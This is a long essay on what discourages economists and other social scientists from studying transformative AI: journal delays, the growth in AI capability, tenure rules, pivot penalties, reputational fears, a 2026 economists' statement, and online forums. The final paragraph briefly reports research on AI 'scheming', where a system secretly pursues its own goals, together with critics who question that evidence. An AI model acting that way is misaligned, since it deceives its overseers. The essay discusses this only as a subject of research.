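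The American Sociological Association's *2025 Editorial Summary Table* (2026) reports that editors of the *American Sociological Review* rejected 53% of 631 new manuscripts without review, after a little over a week on average. Decisions on the other manuscripts took about 13 weeks, and 18% of those decisions were invitations to revise.

These numbers aren't comparable to the 25 months in economics, because they only cover the time to a first decision, and many of those decisions are desk rejections. The closest match is the 13 months for political science and psychology combined, which had risen to 14 by 2020. Hadavand and colleagues tried several times to get the same information from the two leading sociology journals and failed. On SciRev, a site where researchers rate journals, authors report a total of about seven months for accepted papers at the *American Sociological Review*, but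 the journal's page has only 16 reviews.

Some of the speed in journal decisions comes from rejecting more papers before peer review. The *American Political Science Review* editors (2025) now decide on more papers themselves, partly because referees are hard to find. Their desk rejection rate rose considerably and their median decision times fell. They still worry about the total wait, and in a note on these changes they call published studies "often old news".

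### AI-written submissions

Authors can now write papers much faster with AI, so the queues could grow. The best evidence comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. Submissions there rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to an analysis of 6,957 submissions summarised in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Most of the growth was in papers with a lot of AI-written text. The blogger dshr (2026) quotes the same analysis as finding that most submissions used AI by February 2026. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* adds that the editors reject most of these papers, many at the first screening.

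Other journals have begun to restrict submissions. Reiter and Berinsky (2026), in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, announced that from 4 November 2026 nobody may submit more than three papers to the *American Journal of Political Science* in twelve months. One scholar had submitted six in four months. They report a 19% rise in submissions between 2025 and 2026, but this may be exaggerated because the journal closed for part of 2025 while its editors changed. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that *The Accounting Review* now allows each author eight new submissions in two years and that *California Management Review* has introduced a fee.

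Economists disagree about how much AI will increase submissions to journals. Scott Cunningham expects authors to submit so many quickly produced papers that editors will raise fees and reject most submissions at a glance. Joshua Gans doubts this. He has spent a year trying to write papers faster with AI and thinks that good ones still take as long as before, because someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. He also thinks that experienced editors can easily spot papers that lack this judgement. So far, growth on the preprint server arXiv has sped up only modestly. The blogger paulgp found that the number of new economics papers there grew by 19% a year between 2024 and 2026, compared with 14% in the two years before.

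Submissions also seem to be growing fastest at smaller journals. In the first quarter of 2026, they rose by 81% at the smallest journals and by 20% at the largest, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026), which doesn't establish the cause.

So far there is little sign that authors are waiting longer. The *American Journal of Political Science* received papers at a record rate in 2025 and still made decisions faster than the year before. But the turnaround figures end in 2025, and some of the largest increases in submissions came later. For now, a more likely effect is that editors spend less time on each paper at the first screening. This would hurt scenario studies, because an editor can recognise a familiar kind of paper in a few minutes but may need much longer to see the point of an unfamiliar one.

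### What AI can do after 25 months

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute gives a more recent doubling time of about four months, at an 80% success rate.

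If the length doubles every $d$ months, then over a wait of $t$ months it grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$. For the average wait in economics, this gives

$$2^{25/4} \approx 76 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{25/7} \approx 12$$

or a little over six doublings at the faster rate and about three and a half at the slower one. Suppose the best system could do a ten-minute task when the author submitted the paper. By the time of acceptance, the best system could do a two-hour task at the slower rate and a task of almost 13 hours at the faster one. Over the 14 months typical of the political science and psychology journals, the length would grow about 11-fold or fourfold.

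This calculation shows how much the technology may have changed during review, but not how much the paper's conclusions should change as a result. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and it considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. The estimates also don't directly measure economic effects. A system that can do tasks 76 times as long won't necessarily raise productivity 76 times as much, and companies take years to adopt new tools. If most call centres still used an assistant from 2021, an estimate from 2021 would still describe them fairly well.

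### How "Generative AI at Work" aged

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's call-centre study was an academic success, but it was published in 2025, at least four years after the main rollout of the AI assistant it examined, around the end of 2020. The working paper was public for only about half of that time. Even if a journal had accepted it immediately, the published results would have been about an assistant from before ChatGPT.

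The finding people quote, a 15% rise in problems resolved per hour, is the most outdated, because a manager who buys a far better system today can't expect the same gain. The comparison between new agents with the assistant and experienced agents without it is outdated for the same reason. Less skilled agents did gain more, but that pattern doesn't hold in every setting, so it no longer supports a general rule.

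Other parts have lasted. The staggered rollout is still a good way to measure the effect of a workplace tool, and another economist could use the same design to study a newer one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggested that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to newer agents, which remains a useful idea about any system that learns from skilled workers. Their caution about wages and employment in the whole economy still applies.

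The parts that lasted are mostly a method and a mechanism, and the part that became outdated is a measurement. I expect this to be true of AI research in general, since a measurement describes a particular system at a particular time, while a theoretical result applies whenever its assumptions hold.

A model of how much risk society should accept in exchange for growth isn't about any particular product, so new releases can't make it outdated.

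Theoretical work can also become outdated. A model that assumes AI will only ever do routine work loses its interest once AI does other kinds, and a scenario study that names a year may be published after that year has passed. But delay can also help a scenario study in a way it can't help an estimate of what an old AI model did, because a premise that seemed far-fetched to referees at submission may seem reasonable two years later.

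Economics journals favour precise estimates of a single effect, which are the kind of work on AI that dates fastest. They also handle this work more slowly. At the three journals in the delay study, theory papers went through fewer rounds of review and spent a little over two months less with editors and referees than other papers. Hadavand and colleagues suggest that a theory paper is more or less correct or incorrect when it is submitted, which leaves less to revise.

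### Delay and the tenure clock

Economists submit a paper to one journal at a time, so the waits add up. The example below follows an assistant professor who starts a paper on the first day of the job. The waits are assumptions, though the last one matches the average for leading economics journals.

| Step | Assumed months | Months since starting the job |
|---|---|---|
| Write the paper | 12 | 12 |
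| First journal rejects it after review | 5 | 17 |
| Second journal desk-rejects it | 1 | 18 |
| Third journal rejects it after review | 5 | 23 |
| Prepare the paper for three new journals | 3 | 26 |
| Fourth journal accepts it after revisions | 25 | 51 |

Suppose that the tenure clock runs for six years and the committee closes the file after five, at month 60. The paper is accepted nine months before then. Two more rejections after review, at six months each including preparation, would delay acceptance to month 63. If the last journal took at least 42 months, as happened with a tenth of the articles from 2012 and 2013, acceptance would come in month 68 at the earliest. In the table's 39 months from finished draft to acceptance, the length of task that AI can complete would have grown almost 50-fold even at the slower rate.

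The example is optimistic in assuming that the paper gets into a leading journal, since most never do. But it may overstate the delay, because desk rejections can be very quick. Growiec and Prettner received eight rejections and an acceptance in little more than a year.

An invitation to revise a paper is of limited help to someone whose tenure or promotion file is about to close. Hadavand and colleagues say that universities discount such invitations heavily because many don't lead to publication. They add that senior administrators often compare young economists with colleagues from disciplines that publish faster, and don't realise how much longer economists wait.

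Slow journals can't by themselves explain why economists avoid transformative AI, because economists who study trade or minimum wages wait just as long. Hadavand and colleagues assume that the delay deters almost nobody from submitting to the top journals, since the rewards are so large. AI research carries the extra risk that a result will be out of date by the time it is published, and this risk is greatest for measurements of current systems. Delay therefore better explains why economists might avoid studying the latest model than why they write so few scenario studies.

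### Working papers as an answer

Readers don't have to wait for the journal when a study is available as a working paper. The call-centre study's main estimate barely changed before publication, so people who read the working paper missed very little.

Hadavand and colleagues think working papers do little to reduce the harm. Administrators and journalists give them less credit because referees haven't checked them, and there are now so many that even specialists struggle to keep up. Hadavand and colleagues' own draft also made a stronger claim than the published article. The abstract of the August 2021 draft called an additional round of revision "productive" of citations. The 2024 abstract says only that additional rounds are "related to" citations, which is all the data can support.

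A working paper can bring an idea into the debate within weeks, at least if the author has access to a series that people read, but it doesn't give a tenure committee the journal acceptance it is looking for. Working papers also work better for well-known economists. Readers will trust a draft by Brynjolfsson because of his earlier work, while a new researcher with an unusual argument about transformative AI needs a journal's approval more.

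### Proposed remedies

Since 2007, *Economic Inquiry*, a general economics journal, has let authors choose a fast track, on which editors accept or reject a paper without ever asking for major revisions. It accepted about 16% of papers on the fast track and 15% on the ordinary track. Among accepted papers, the slowest tenth took at least seven and a half months on the fast track and at least 17 months on the ordinary track. Fast-track papers also received more citations, but authors may have chosen that track for their best papers. Papers with an author between five and ten years past the PhD, when tenure and promotion decisions are common, were over a third more likely to be submitted on the fast track.

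The American Economic Association started a journal for short papers, *American Economic Review: Insights*, which accepted papers after four months on average in 2020 and 2021. At the faster rate, the length of task AI can complete doubles once in that time. Authors can also send some journals the referee reports from a previous rejection. At the association's applied economics journal, papers that came with such reports took 10 months to be accepted, compared with 15 for the rest. The *American Political Science Review* has a similar arrangement with 30 other journals. Hadavand and colleagues would also like editors to limit revisions to about six months, replace referees who take more than three, and desk-reject more papers.

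Most of these measures suit conventional papers best. If editors can't ask for revisions, a referee who objects to one assumption in a scenario study can only recommend rejection, even if the author could have fixed the problem in a week. Reusing old referee reports saves time when the previous journal only found the paper too narrow, but it doesn't help an author whose referees rejected the whole approach. The papers in *Insights* average 17 pages, which leaves little room for an author who must first defend the premise. More desk rejections would mean more papers rejected by editors who have barely read them.

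Faster journals also can't shorten the time before submission. Özler points out that many authors hold a finished draft while they present it at conferences, partly so that likely editors and referees will see it. For measurements of AI, registered reports may be more promising. Referees judge the research design before the results are in, so much of the wait comes before the measurement. The *American Political Science Review* now accepts registered reports, and received 15 in the first eight months under its new editors. An economist or political scientist could get a design approved this way and then run the study on whatever system is current. This wouldn't help with scenario studies, which have no data to collect.

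## Hiring, promotion and reputation

Hiring and tenure committees may give little weight to an economist's paper on transformative AI even after a journal accepts it. At leading American economics departments, the weight they give it depends a great deal on which journal published it.

### Top-five publications and tenure

In *Publishing and promotion in economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) followed tenure-track economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010. They estimated that economists with three articles in the top five journals received tenure in their first post at a rate 370% higher than economists with a similar number of articles in other journals. They later revised the figure to 310%.

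A rate of tenure isn't the same as a chance of tenure, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds. Suppose 20% of the economists without top-five articles have tenure by the end of the clock. If the rate for the others is 4.1 times as high throughout, the share of them with tenure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.20)^{4.1} \approx 0.60$$

or three times as many. That is still a very large difference for a career.

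The comparison can't show that the journal's name makes the difference, because economists with three top-five articles may do better work. Heckman and Moktan therefore also surveyed assistant and associate professors at the top 50 departments, asking them to imagine two candidates with the same number of equally good articles, only one of whom had published in the top five. If departments cared only about quality, each candidate would have an even chance. Respondents at the top ten departments put the chance that the top-five candidate would win tenure or promotion at 0.89 on average, and those at lower-ranked departments put it slightly higher. These are beliefs about tenure committees rather than records of what committees did, but junior professors choose what to write based on such beliefs, whether or not they are accurate.

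Publication in a top five journal is also an unreliable guide to influence. The median article in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is outside the top five, is cited more than the median article in two of the top five journals combined. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, conclude that relying on these journals to identify talent "incentivizes careerism over creativity". They think it pushes young economists towards follow-up work, which is easier to judge, and towards the favourite topics of editors, many of whom serve for a long time.

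None of this is specific to AI, but it suggests that an article outside the top five journals, such as *The Economics of p(doom)*, would do little to help a junior author at one of these departments. The estimates may not apply in Europe, where that paper's authors work.

Heckman and Moktan want departments to read candidates' papers, including unpublished ones, instead of counting journal names. This could do more than faster journals would to help economists who study transformative AI, because much of their work exists only as working papers. It would also give more power to senior colleagues, some of whom will think the subject is silly.

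### The pivot penalty

Most established social scientists built their reputations on other subjects, so studying transformative AI means moving away from what they know. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues used about 26 million scientific papers and a large set of patents to measure how such moves affect the impact of a researcher's work.

They measured how far a researcher had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same person's papers from the previous three years. If $\mathbf{r}$ counts the new paper's references to each journal and $\mathbf{R}$ counts the earlier ones, the size of the pivot is

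$$1 - \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{R}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{R} \rVert}$$

The result is zero if the mix of journals hasn't changed and one if the two sets have no journal in common. For example, an economist who used to cite a labour journal and a growth journal equally, and now cites the growth journal and an AI journal equally, has made a pivot of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues found that 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of papers with the largest pivots. This pivot penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and has grown over the past five decades. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to be published in a journal.

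One objection is that people may change subject because their old research has stopped working, or because they are less committed to any one field. Hill and colleagues addressed this partly by studying researchers who had relied on other people's papers that were later retracted. These researchers had an outside reason to move, and they still faced a penalty.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to transformative AI, because researchers from many fields suddenly turned to one urgent problem. Papers on COVID-19 attracted far more citations than other papers, but COVID-19 papers by researchers who had moved further from their earlier work did worse than the rest. A social scientist who turns to AI might likewise gain from interest in the subject and lose from being new to it. Which effect is larger may depend on how much of their old expertise they can still use. A growth theorist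 who adds AI to a growth model makes a fairly small pivot, because they will keep citing many of the same journals, while a labour economist who starts writing about aligning AI systems makes a large one.

A similar but much smaller penalty exists at the very start of an academic career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large American university. They compared each applicant's previous degree with the programme applied for, adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics. The average change of discipline was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, from a base of 15%. That is about the same as the effect of a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

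Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized change graduated at a rate 10.7% lower. If 70% of their classmates had finished by a given year, about 66% of these students would have. Their publications and citations were neither better nor worse, so there was no sign of the occasional spectacular success that might justify the risk. A letter from a referee in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, but this result wasn't statistically significant on Xiang and colleagues' main measure.

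### Interdisciplinary work in hiring and funding

A study of transformative AI may draw on economics, computer science and political theory. In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on how departments treat such interdisciplinary research. They examined 32,977 people who had earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and found tenure-track posts at American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from zero to one, giving higher scores for citing a wider range of more distant fields.

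In the social sciences, a score higher by 0.1 was associated with 10.5% lower odds of a first post at a university in the top 5%. This is a modest effect, since a candidate with a 10% chance would have about a 9% chance instead. It was weaker when Zheng and colleagues defined top universities more broadly.

The penalty fell mainly on people who stayed in the field of their doctorate. Top universities were more willing than others to hire people from a different field. An economics department may therefore be more willing to hire a computer scientist than an economist whose thesis was half computer science. One likely reason is that departments hire people who resemble their existing members. Existing members at top universities did less interdisciplinary work, and their research was closer to that of less interdisciplinary recruits.

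A strong record did not overcome such doubts in Italy, where academics must pass a national assessment before a university can appoint them as associate or full professors. *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023) examined 55,497 applications to 174 single-discipline panels in 2012. Candidates whose work crossed disciplines were less likely to pass, and the penalty was largest for those with the best records.

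Fini and colleagues think the panels were protecting their disciplines. If panels had only doubted these candidates' ability, a good record should have reassured them. But a successful outsider attracts attention and resources and could change what the discipline studies, while a mediocre one is no threat. The penalty was also larger in small, distinctive disciplines and where panel members were typical of their field, which fits this explanation. I would be cautious about applying it to American departments, which make their own decisions and often compete for well-known people.

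Funding bodies seem to have similar preferences. Lindell Bromham and colleagues studied 18,476 proposals to an Australian Research Council programme between 2010 and 2014, according to a summary by Nature Asia. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, even after the researchers accounted for the main field and the number of fields involved.

Other evidence suggests that disciplinary boundaries are less of a barrier. Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, in *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, linked the doctorates and posts of 107,039 American faculty members and found that 37% worked in a field other than that of their doctorate. Even in economics, which has a reputation for being closed, 22% of faculty had doctorates from other fields. Faculty who changed fields found their first tenure-track post 7.1 years after their doctorate on average, compared with 5.4 years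 for those who stayed. Over the next five years, they were 6.3% more productive than those who stayed, but the figures leave out anyone who gave up during the longer wait.

About three quarters of them had changed department but not subject, since their research had fitted one of the two fields all along. Economists in particular often move to departments of management, finance, business or public policy. For someone studying transformative AI, such a post may be a more realistic aim than persuading an economics department to change its standards.

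### What the risk looks like at each career stage

These studies have different lessons for a doctoral student, an untenured professor and a tenured one. An economics student who works on AI hasn't changed discipline in Xiang and colleagues' sense, so the admissions penalty concerns people who want to enter economics from, say, philosophy or computer science. They can probably reduce it by working with an economist who will write them a recommendation letter. Students already in an economics programme have more reason to worry about Zheng and colleagues' result. For them, the safest choice is a thesis that uses recognisably economic methods, even if its subject is unusual. Students who would be happy in a business or policy school can take more risk.

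Untenured professors at leading departments have the strongest reason to avoid research on transformative AI. A year on a scenario study takes time away from papers with a better chance at a top-five journal, and the tenure clock doesn't stop. The pivot penalty also makes the study more likely to attract few citations. A reasonable compromise is to write one paper on transformative AI that uses existing expertise, alongside a conventional set of articles, though the subject then gets only part of their time during some of their most productive years.

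Tenured professors can publish on transformative AI without risking their jobs. They still face the pivot penalty, which Hill and colleagues found at all career stages, and they may still want grants, a promotion to full professor or an offer from a better university. If they recruit a doctoral student to a project on transformative AI, they pass much of the career risk to someone without tenure.

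None of the studies looked at transformative AI, so all of this is inference. AI is a popular subject, and a department that usually penalises unusual combinations might make an exception for it. But a candidate who has measured how a chatbot affects sales is in a different position from one who models an economy without human workers, and a count of successful "AI economists" would include both. Researchers could get better evidence by following recent candidates with similar records and comparing those whose main paper was on transformative AI with the rest. They could also send academics two versions of a candidate's file that differ only in research subject, and ask whom they would interview.

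### The fear of looking like a crank

Hiring and promotion rules explain only part of social scientists' reluctance to study transformative AI. Colleagues may also decide that someone who talks about superhuman AI is a crank, associate them with effective altruism or an AI company, or remember a prediction that failed. A tenured professor who has nothing left to gain from another article in a top-five journal might still care about these risks to their reputation.

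In his essay, joelbkr accepts that economists who speak up may look like cranks. He thinks the risk is clearly worth taking, because the potential benefits are large and because the doubters' view "will soon be untenable". The second reason depends on his forecast of AI progress. An economist who expects progress to slow down has no reason to expect their reputation to recover with time, so this argument is most persuasive to people who already share his forecast.

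He also reports knowing tenured professors at top-ten departments who privately agree with an argument made by his colleague Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR. Cunningham argues that AI has a greater than 10% chance of exceeding human performance on virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, and that economists should treat this as urgently as the Second World War or COVID-19.

If these professors say the opposite in public, they are engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one doesn't privately hold, because of what others would think. Kuran set out the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He had earlier used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many participants. Citizens who disliked their governments had pretended to support them, so nobody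 knew how many others felt the same.

A professor who privately worries about AI but joins in when colleagues laugh at the subject is falsifying their views. Keeping quiet isn't falsification, strictly speaking, but it has a similar effect because others who are worried still conclude that they are alone.

### How a cascade starts

In Kuran's account, people differ in how much company they need before they will say what they think. Let $\tau_i$ be the number of colleagues who must already have spoken before person $i$ speaks. If $n_t$ people have spoken so far, the number at the next step is

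$$n_{t+1} = \#\{\, i : \tau_i \le n_t \,\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of people for whom".

In a hypothetical department, ten economists all privately take transformative AI seriously, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must say so publicly before they will. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The economist with a threshold of zero speaks first. Everyone else needs at least two others to have spoken, so nobody follows, and the department appears to have one eccentric member.

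Now suppose one of the economists with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person to speak first. That economist joins the first speaker, which makes two, so the remaining economist with a threshold of 2 joins as well. Three speakers are enough for the next economist, and so on until all ten have spoken. One person's lower threshold was enough to cause this, without any change in anyone's private opinion about AI. This is a preference cascade, and joelbkr urges economists to help start one.

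The example works only because all ten agreed from the start. If seven of them really thought the idea was nonsense, at most three people would speak up after the same small change. A cascade reveals opinions that people already hold, so it stays small where most people are sincerely unconvinced.

The report of private agreement is weak evidence that many professors agree, though it would be important if they did. It appears in a footnote without names or numbers, and two or three professors would be enough to make it true. It also comes from someone who wants economists to join his field. Professors who agree with him are more likely to seek him out, and some who disagree may be polite about it. A professor can also agree that something has a 10% chance of happening and still think it probably won't.

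There is better evidence that economists misjudge one another in general. In Andre and Falk's survey, for example, economists greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted research to put more weight on importance. That makes hidden agreement about AI plausible. Researchers could test for it directly by anonymously surveying economists on both what they think of transformative AI and what they expect their colleagues to think.

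joelbkr's own recommendations are less risky than his language suggests. Some of the projects he wants would look perfectly normal to an economist, including randomised trials of AI use in technical work and surveys that track the same workers' productivity over time. He is dismissive of applied studies of "yesterday's AI", but the difference is often in which system and which workers an economist studies rather than in the method. A junior economist could run one of these trials without first telling anyone that superintelligence may be near.

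### Effective altruism and AI companies

Colleagues who find a paper on transformative AI sensible may still distrust the AI safety community and the effective altruists who fund much of it. Effective altruism's reputation suffered in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and his foundation had funded work on the risks of AI. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

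Other critics object to the ideas themselves. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence grew out of a group of related ideologies, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology. They trace these ideologies to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, noting, for example, that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist. They argue that some proponents of these ideologies still rank people by intelligence, as eugenicists did.

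Gebru and Torres also object to general-purpose AI on engineering grounds. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical device because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can show that it is safe. They would prefer small systems with a defined purpose. They also argue that the race to build general ones already harms people through poorly paid data work and the concentration of power in a few companies. In their view, talk of saving humanity from a future AI lets those companies present themselves as responsible while they continue the race.

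The history alone doesn't refute any particular argument about AI. Julian Huxley's beliefs don't affect whether a model of wages is correct, and an economist can write one without holding any view on longtermism. The engineering objection is stronger, but it is an argument against building such systems. Social scientists could accept it and still study what will happen if companies build them anyway. Gebru and Torres make a good practical point about money and influence. If a small group of funders pays for most research on a subject, readers may reasonably ask whether it also influences which questions people study.

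In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how researchers study existential risk. They said that some colleagues had urged them not to publish it and had worried that it would cost them funding. This is their own account, and funders may not have intended to punish anyone. But it shows that social scientists in this area can fear for their reputation whether their work looks too close to effective altruism, which may put off a sociology department, or criticises it, which may put off the people most likely to fund the research.

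Links to AI companies create a similar problem, and they are now common among leading researchers. Anton Korinek, one of the best-known economists of transformative AI, joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. He is on leave from the University of Virginia. Such a post gives an economist access to data and people who know what is coming next. It also gives critics, especially those who already see warnings about AI as advertising, an easy reason to dismiss the results.

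An author can reduce these suspicions by disclosing funding, publishing data and code, and working with people outside the community. None of this helps if a reader already sees the subject itself as a sign of membership in it. That reaction is probably more common in sociology and in science and technology studies, where critiques like Gebru and Torres's are familiar, than in economics.

### Being wrong in public

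If an author predicts that most office jobs will disappear by 2030 and is wrong, everyone will notice. But few people will hold it against an author if their estimate of how an AI tool affected one firm in 2021 doesn't apply to other firms.

Sceptics also risk being remembered for a wrong prediction. In 1998 Paul Krugman wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. People still quote this at him. It doesn't seem to have harmed his career much, since he won the Nobel Prize in economics ten years later for his work on trade.

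Krugman was already famous in 1998, however, and had a large body of other work. A new assistant professor whose one well-known paper turned out to be wrong about AI would have much less to fall back on. The danger is greatest for authors who forecast dates. A scenario study makes no such forecast, but journalists and colleagues may drop the "if" when they repeat its conclusions, so it makes sense for a junior author to state the condition in the abstract, and perhaps in the title.

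Keeping quiet about transformative AI looks safer than discussing it because nobody keeps track of which economists failed to mention something important. If transformative AI does arrive soon, the profession as a whole may look foolish, but few individual economists will. Each economist therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to speak up first.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

On 13 July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a joint statement whose first signatories were more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. Two days later it had almost 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

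The 88-word statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to "understand the economics of transformative AI" and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

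The list of signatories is more surprising than the text. Lichtenberg describes Daron Acemoglu as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, and says he once called much of the discussion "brainless". Acemoglu signed, as did Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that today's language models can lead to human-level intelligence, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. So did Krugman and economists and historians with very different politics, such as Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson.

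They could all sign the statement because signing it required little agreement. It uses "may" and "could", gives no probabilities, and doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. Someone who puts the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 3% could sign it honestly. Acemoglu's comment was about redirecting AI so that it benefits workers and society, which he could want even if he expected only modest gains. We therefore can't infer from the signatures how many economists share Cunningham's view that the chance is above 10%.

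The statement does make the subject safer to discuss. An assistant professor who brings up transformative AI can now point to sixteen laureates who think economists should study it. The organisers released more than 200 names at once, so nobody had to go first in public, and anyone willing to sign once 200 others had could then do so without standing out. Universities have also claimed some of the credit. Buie-Moltz (2026) publicised Korinek's role for his business school in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, which suggests that the school does not find the work embarrassing.

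The jump to almost 2,000 names in two days looks like a cascade, but many of the later signatories may have held the same views openly for years and only needed a way to sign. Others may be falsifying their preferences by signing despite private doubts. Kuran's theory allows for this, because once a view becomes respectable, people who doubt it have a reason to hide their doubts.

The statement helps less with the other reputational risks. Its signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's finance chief and an Anthropic co-founder, so readers who suspect that AI companies promote such warnings will have more reason for suspicion. It also does not protect an author whose scenario turns out badly wrong, because the signatories endorsed only claims about what could happen.

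No promotion rule changed either. Tenure committees still count the same journals, and signing a statement isn't a publication. The organisers' jobs show where people have been able to study the subject so far. Korinek and Agrawal are professors at business schools, Brynjolfsson runs a research lab at Stanford, and Cunningham works outside the university. None of them had to earn tenure in an economics department by publishing scenario studies of transformative AI.

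The statement could still affect careers indirectly, because many of its signatories referee papers, sit on hiring committees and write letters for tenure cases. Those who meant what they signed could tell committees that a good paper on transformative AI deserves as much credit as a good paper on trade, and tell editors that an unfamiliar premise isn't by itself a reason to reject a paper. These letters and reports are confidential, so outsiders would notice the change only later, when junior economists started winning tenure with this kind of work.

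## Forums and preprint servers

Social scientists who don't want to wait for journals or tenure committees to change can post their work on transformative AI online. Most AI safety researchers already do this, using public forums, their institutes' websites and arXiv, which began in physics and now carries much of the new research in computer science. The work doesn't need peer review before it appears, and readers comment on it in public.

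LessWrong, the best known of these forums, is a discussion site about human rationality that many people who work on AI alignment now use. The Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot. The Effective Altruism Forum covers the movement's causes, from malaria to AI, and the guide for economists described earlier appeared there. Readers vote posts up or down, and on LessWrong the votes of established members count more.

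Newcomers can post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, though moderators look at first posts. The Alignment Forum is much harder to join. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, authors must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by writing good posts about alignment on LessWrong. A job in AI alignment isn't enough, so twenty years of journal articles would give a sociologist little advantage.

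### What a social scientist gains and loses

Forums and preprint servers appeal to researchers because they are fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he thinks is far too slow for research on the newest systems. An economist who would otherwise wait two years for a journal saves much more time.

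Forum readers also know things that journal referees may not. A labour economist who assumes that AI can't manage long projects might hear within hours from someone who tests whether it can. Other readers give out grants or advise people who do. Transformer reports that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Much of the field's hiring depends on people already knowing one another. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than a stranger from the internet. An outsider can become known by writing a good series of posts.

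Forum posts and preprints don't count towards tenure. Many universities track publications with Scopus or Web of Science, which don't index forum posts. In the comments on Growiec's post about his eight rejections, one participant wanted a new journal for work on transformative AI but insisted that these databases would have to list it.

Authors also lose criticism from their own discipline, and may not notice. For example, some argue that governments funded by AI instead of taxes on workers might come to resemble oil states. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. A referee at a political science journal would expect the author to address this dispute.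 An AI engineer commenting on a forum has probably never heard of it, so the author could receive many approving comments without learning that the comparison is contested.

Similarly, in computer science, researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of what the parts of a neural network do) pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods.

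Posting on a forum may also harm the author's reputation. LessWrong hosts careful technical discussion, but Transformer notes that it also hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics". A sociologist who posts there would have to justify the choice to colleagues who agree with Gebru and Torres about the origins of AI safety.

### The case against a closed community

David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 about why AI safety researchers outside universities don't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is fair for an engineer whose colleagues will soon use the result. It is much weaker for a social scientist, because the people who might act on a study of AI and democracy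 include civil servants and legislators who don't read LessWrong.

A small research community can also convince itself of claims on weak evidence. Transformer cites a group of researchers who worry about this in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They say that a small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of these papers, and that people who already fear rogue AI may be too quick to see signs of it. They compare the work to experiments fifty years ago in which researchers convinced themselves that apes had learned language. The critics want stronger evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

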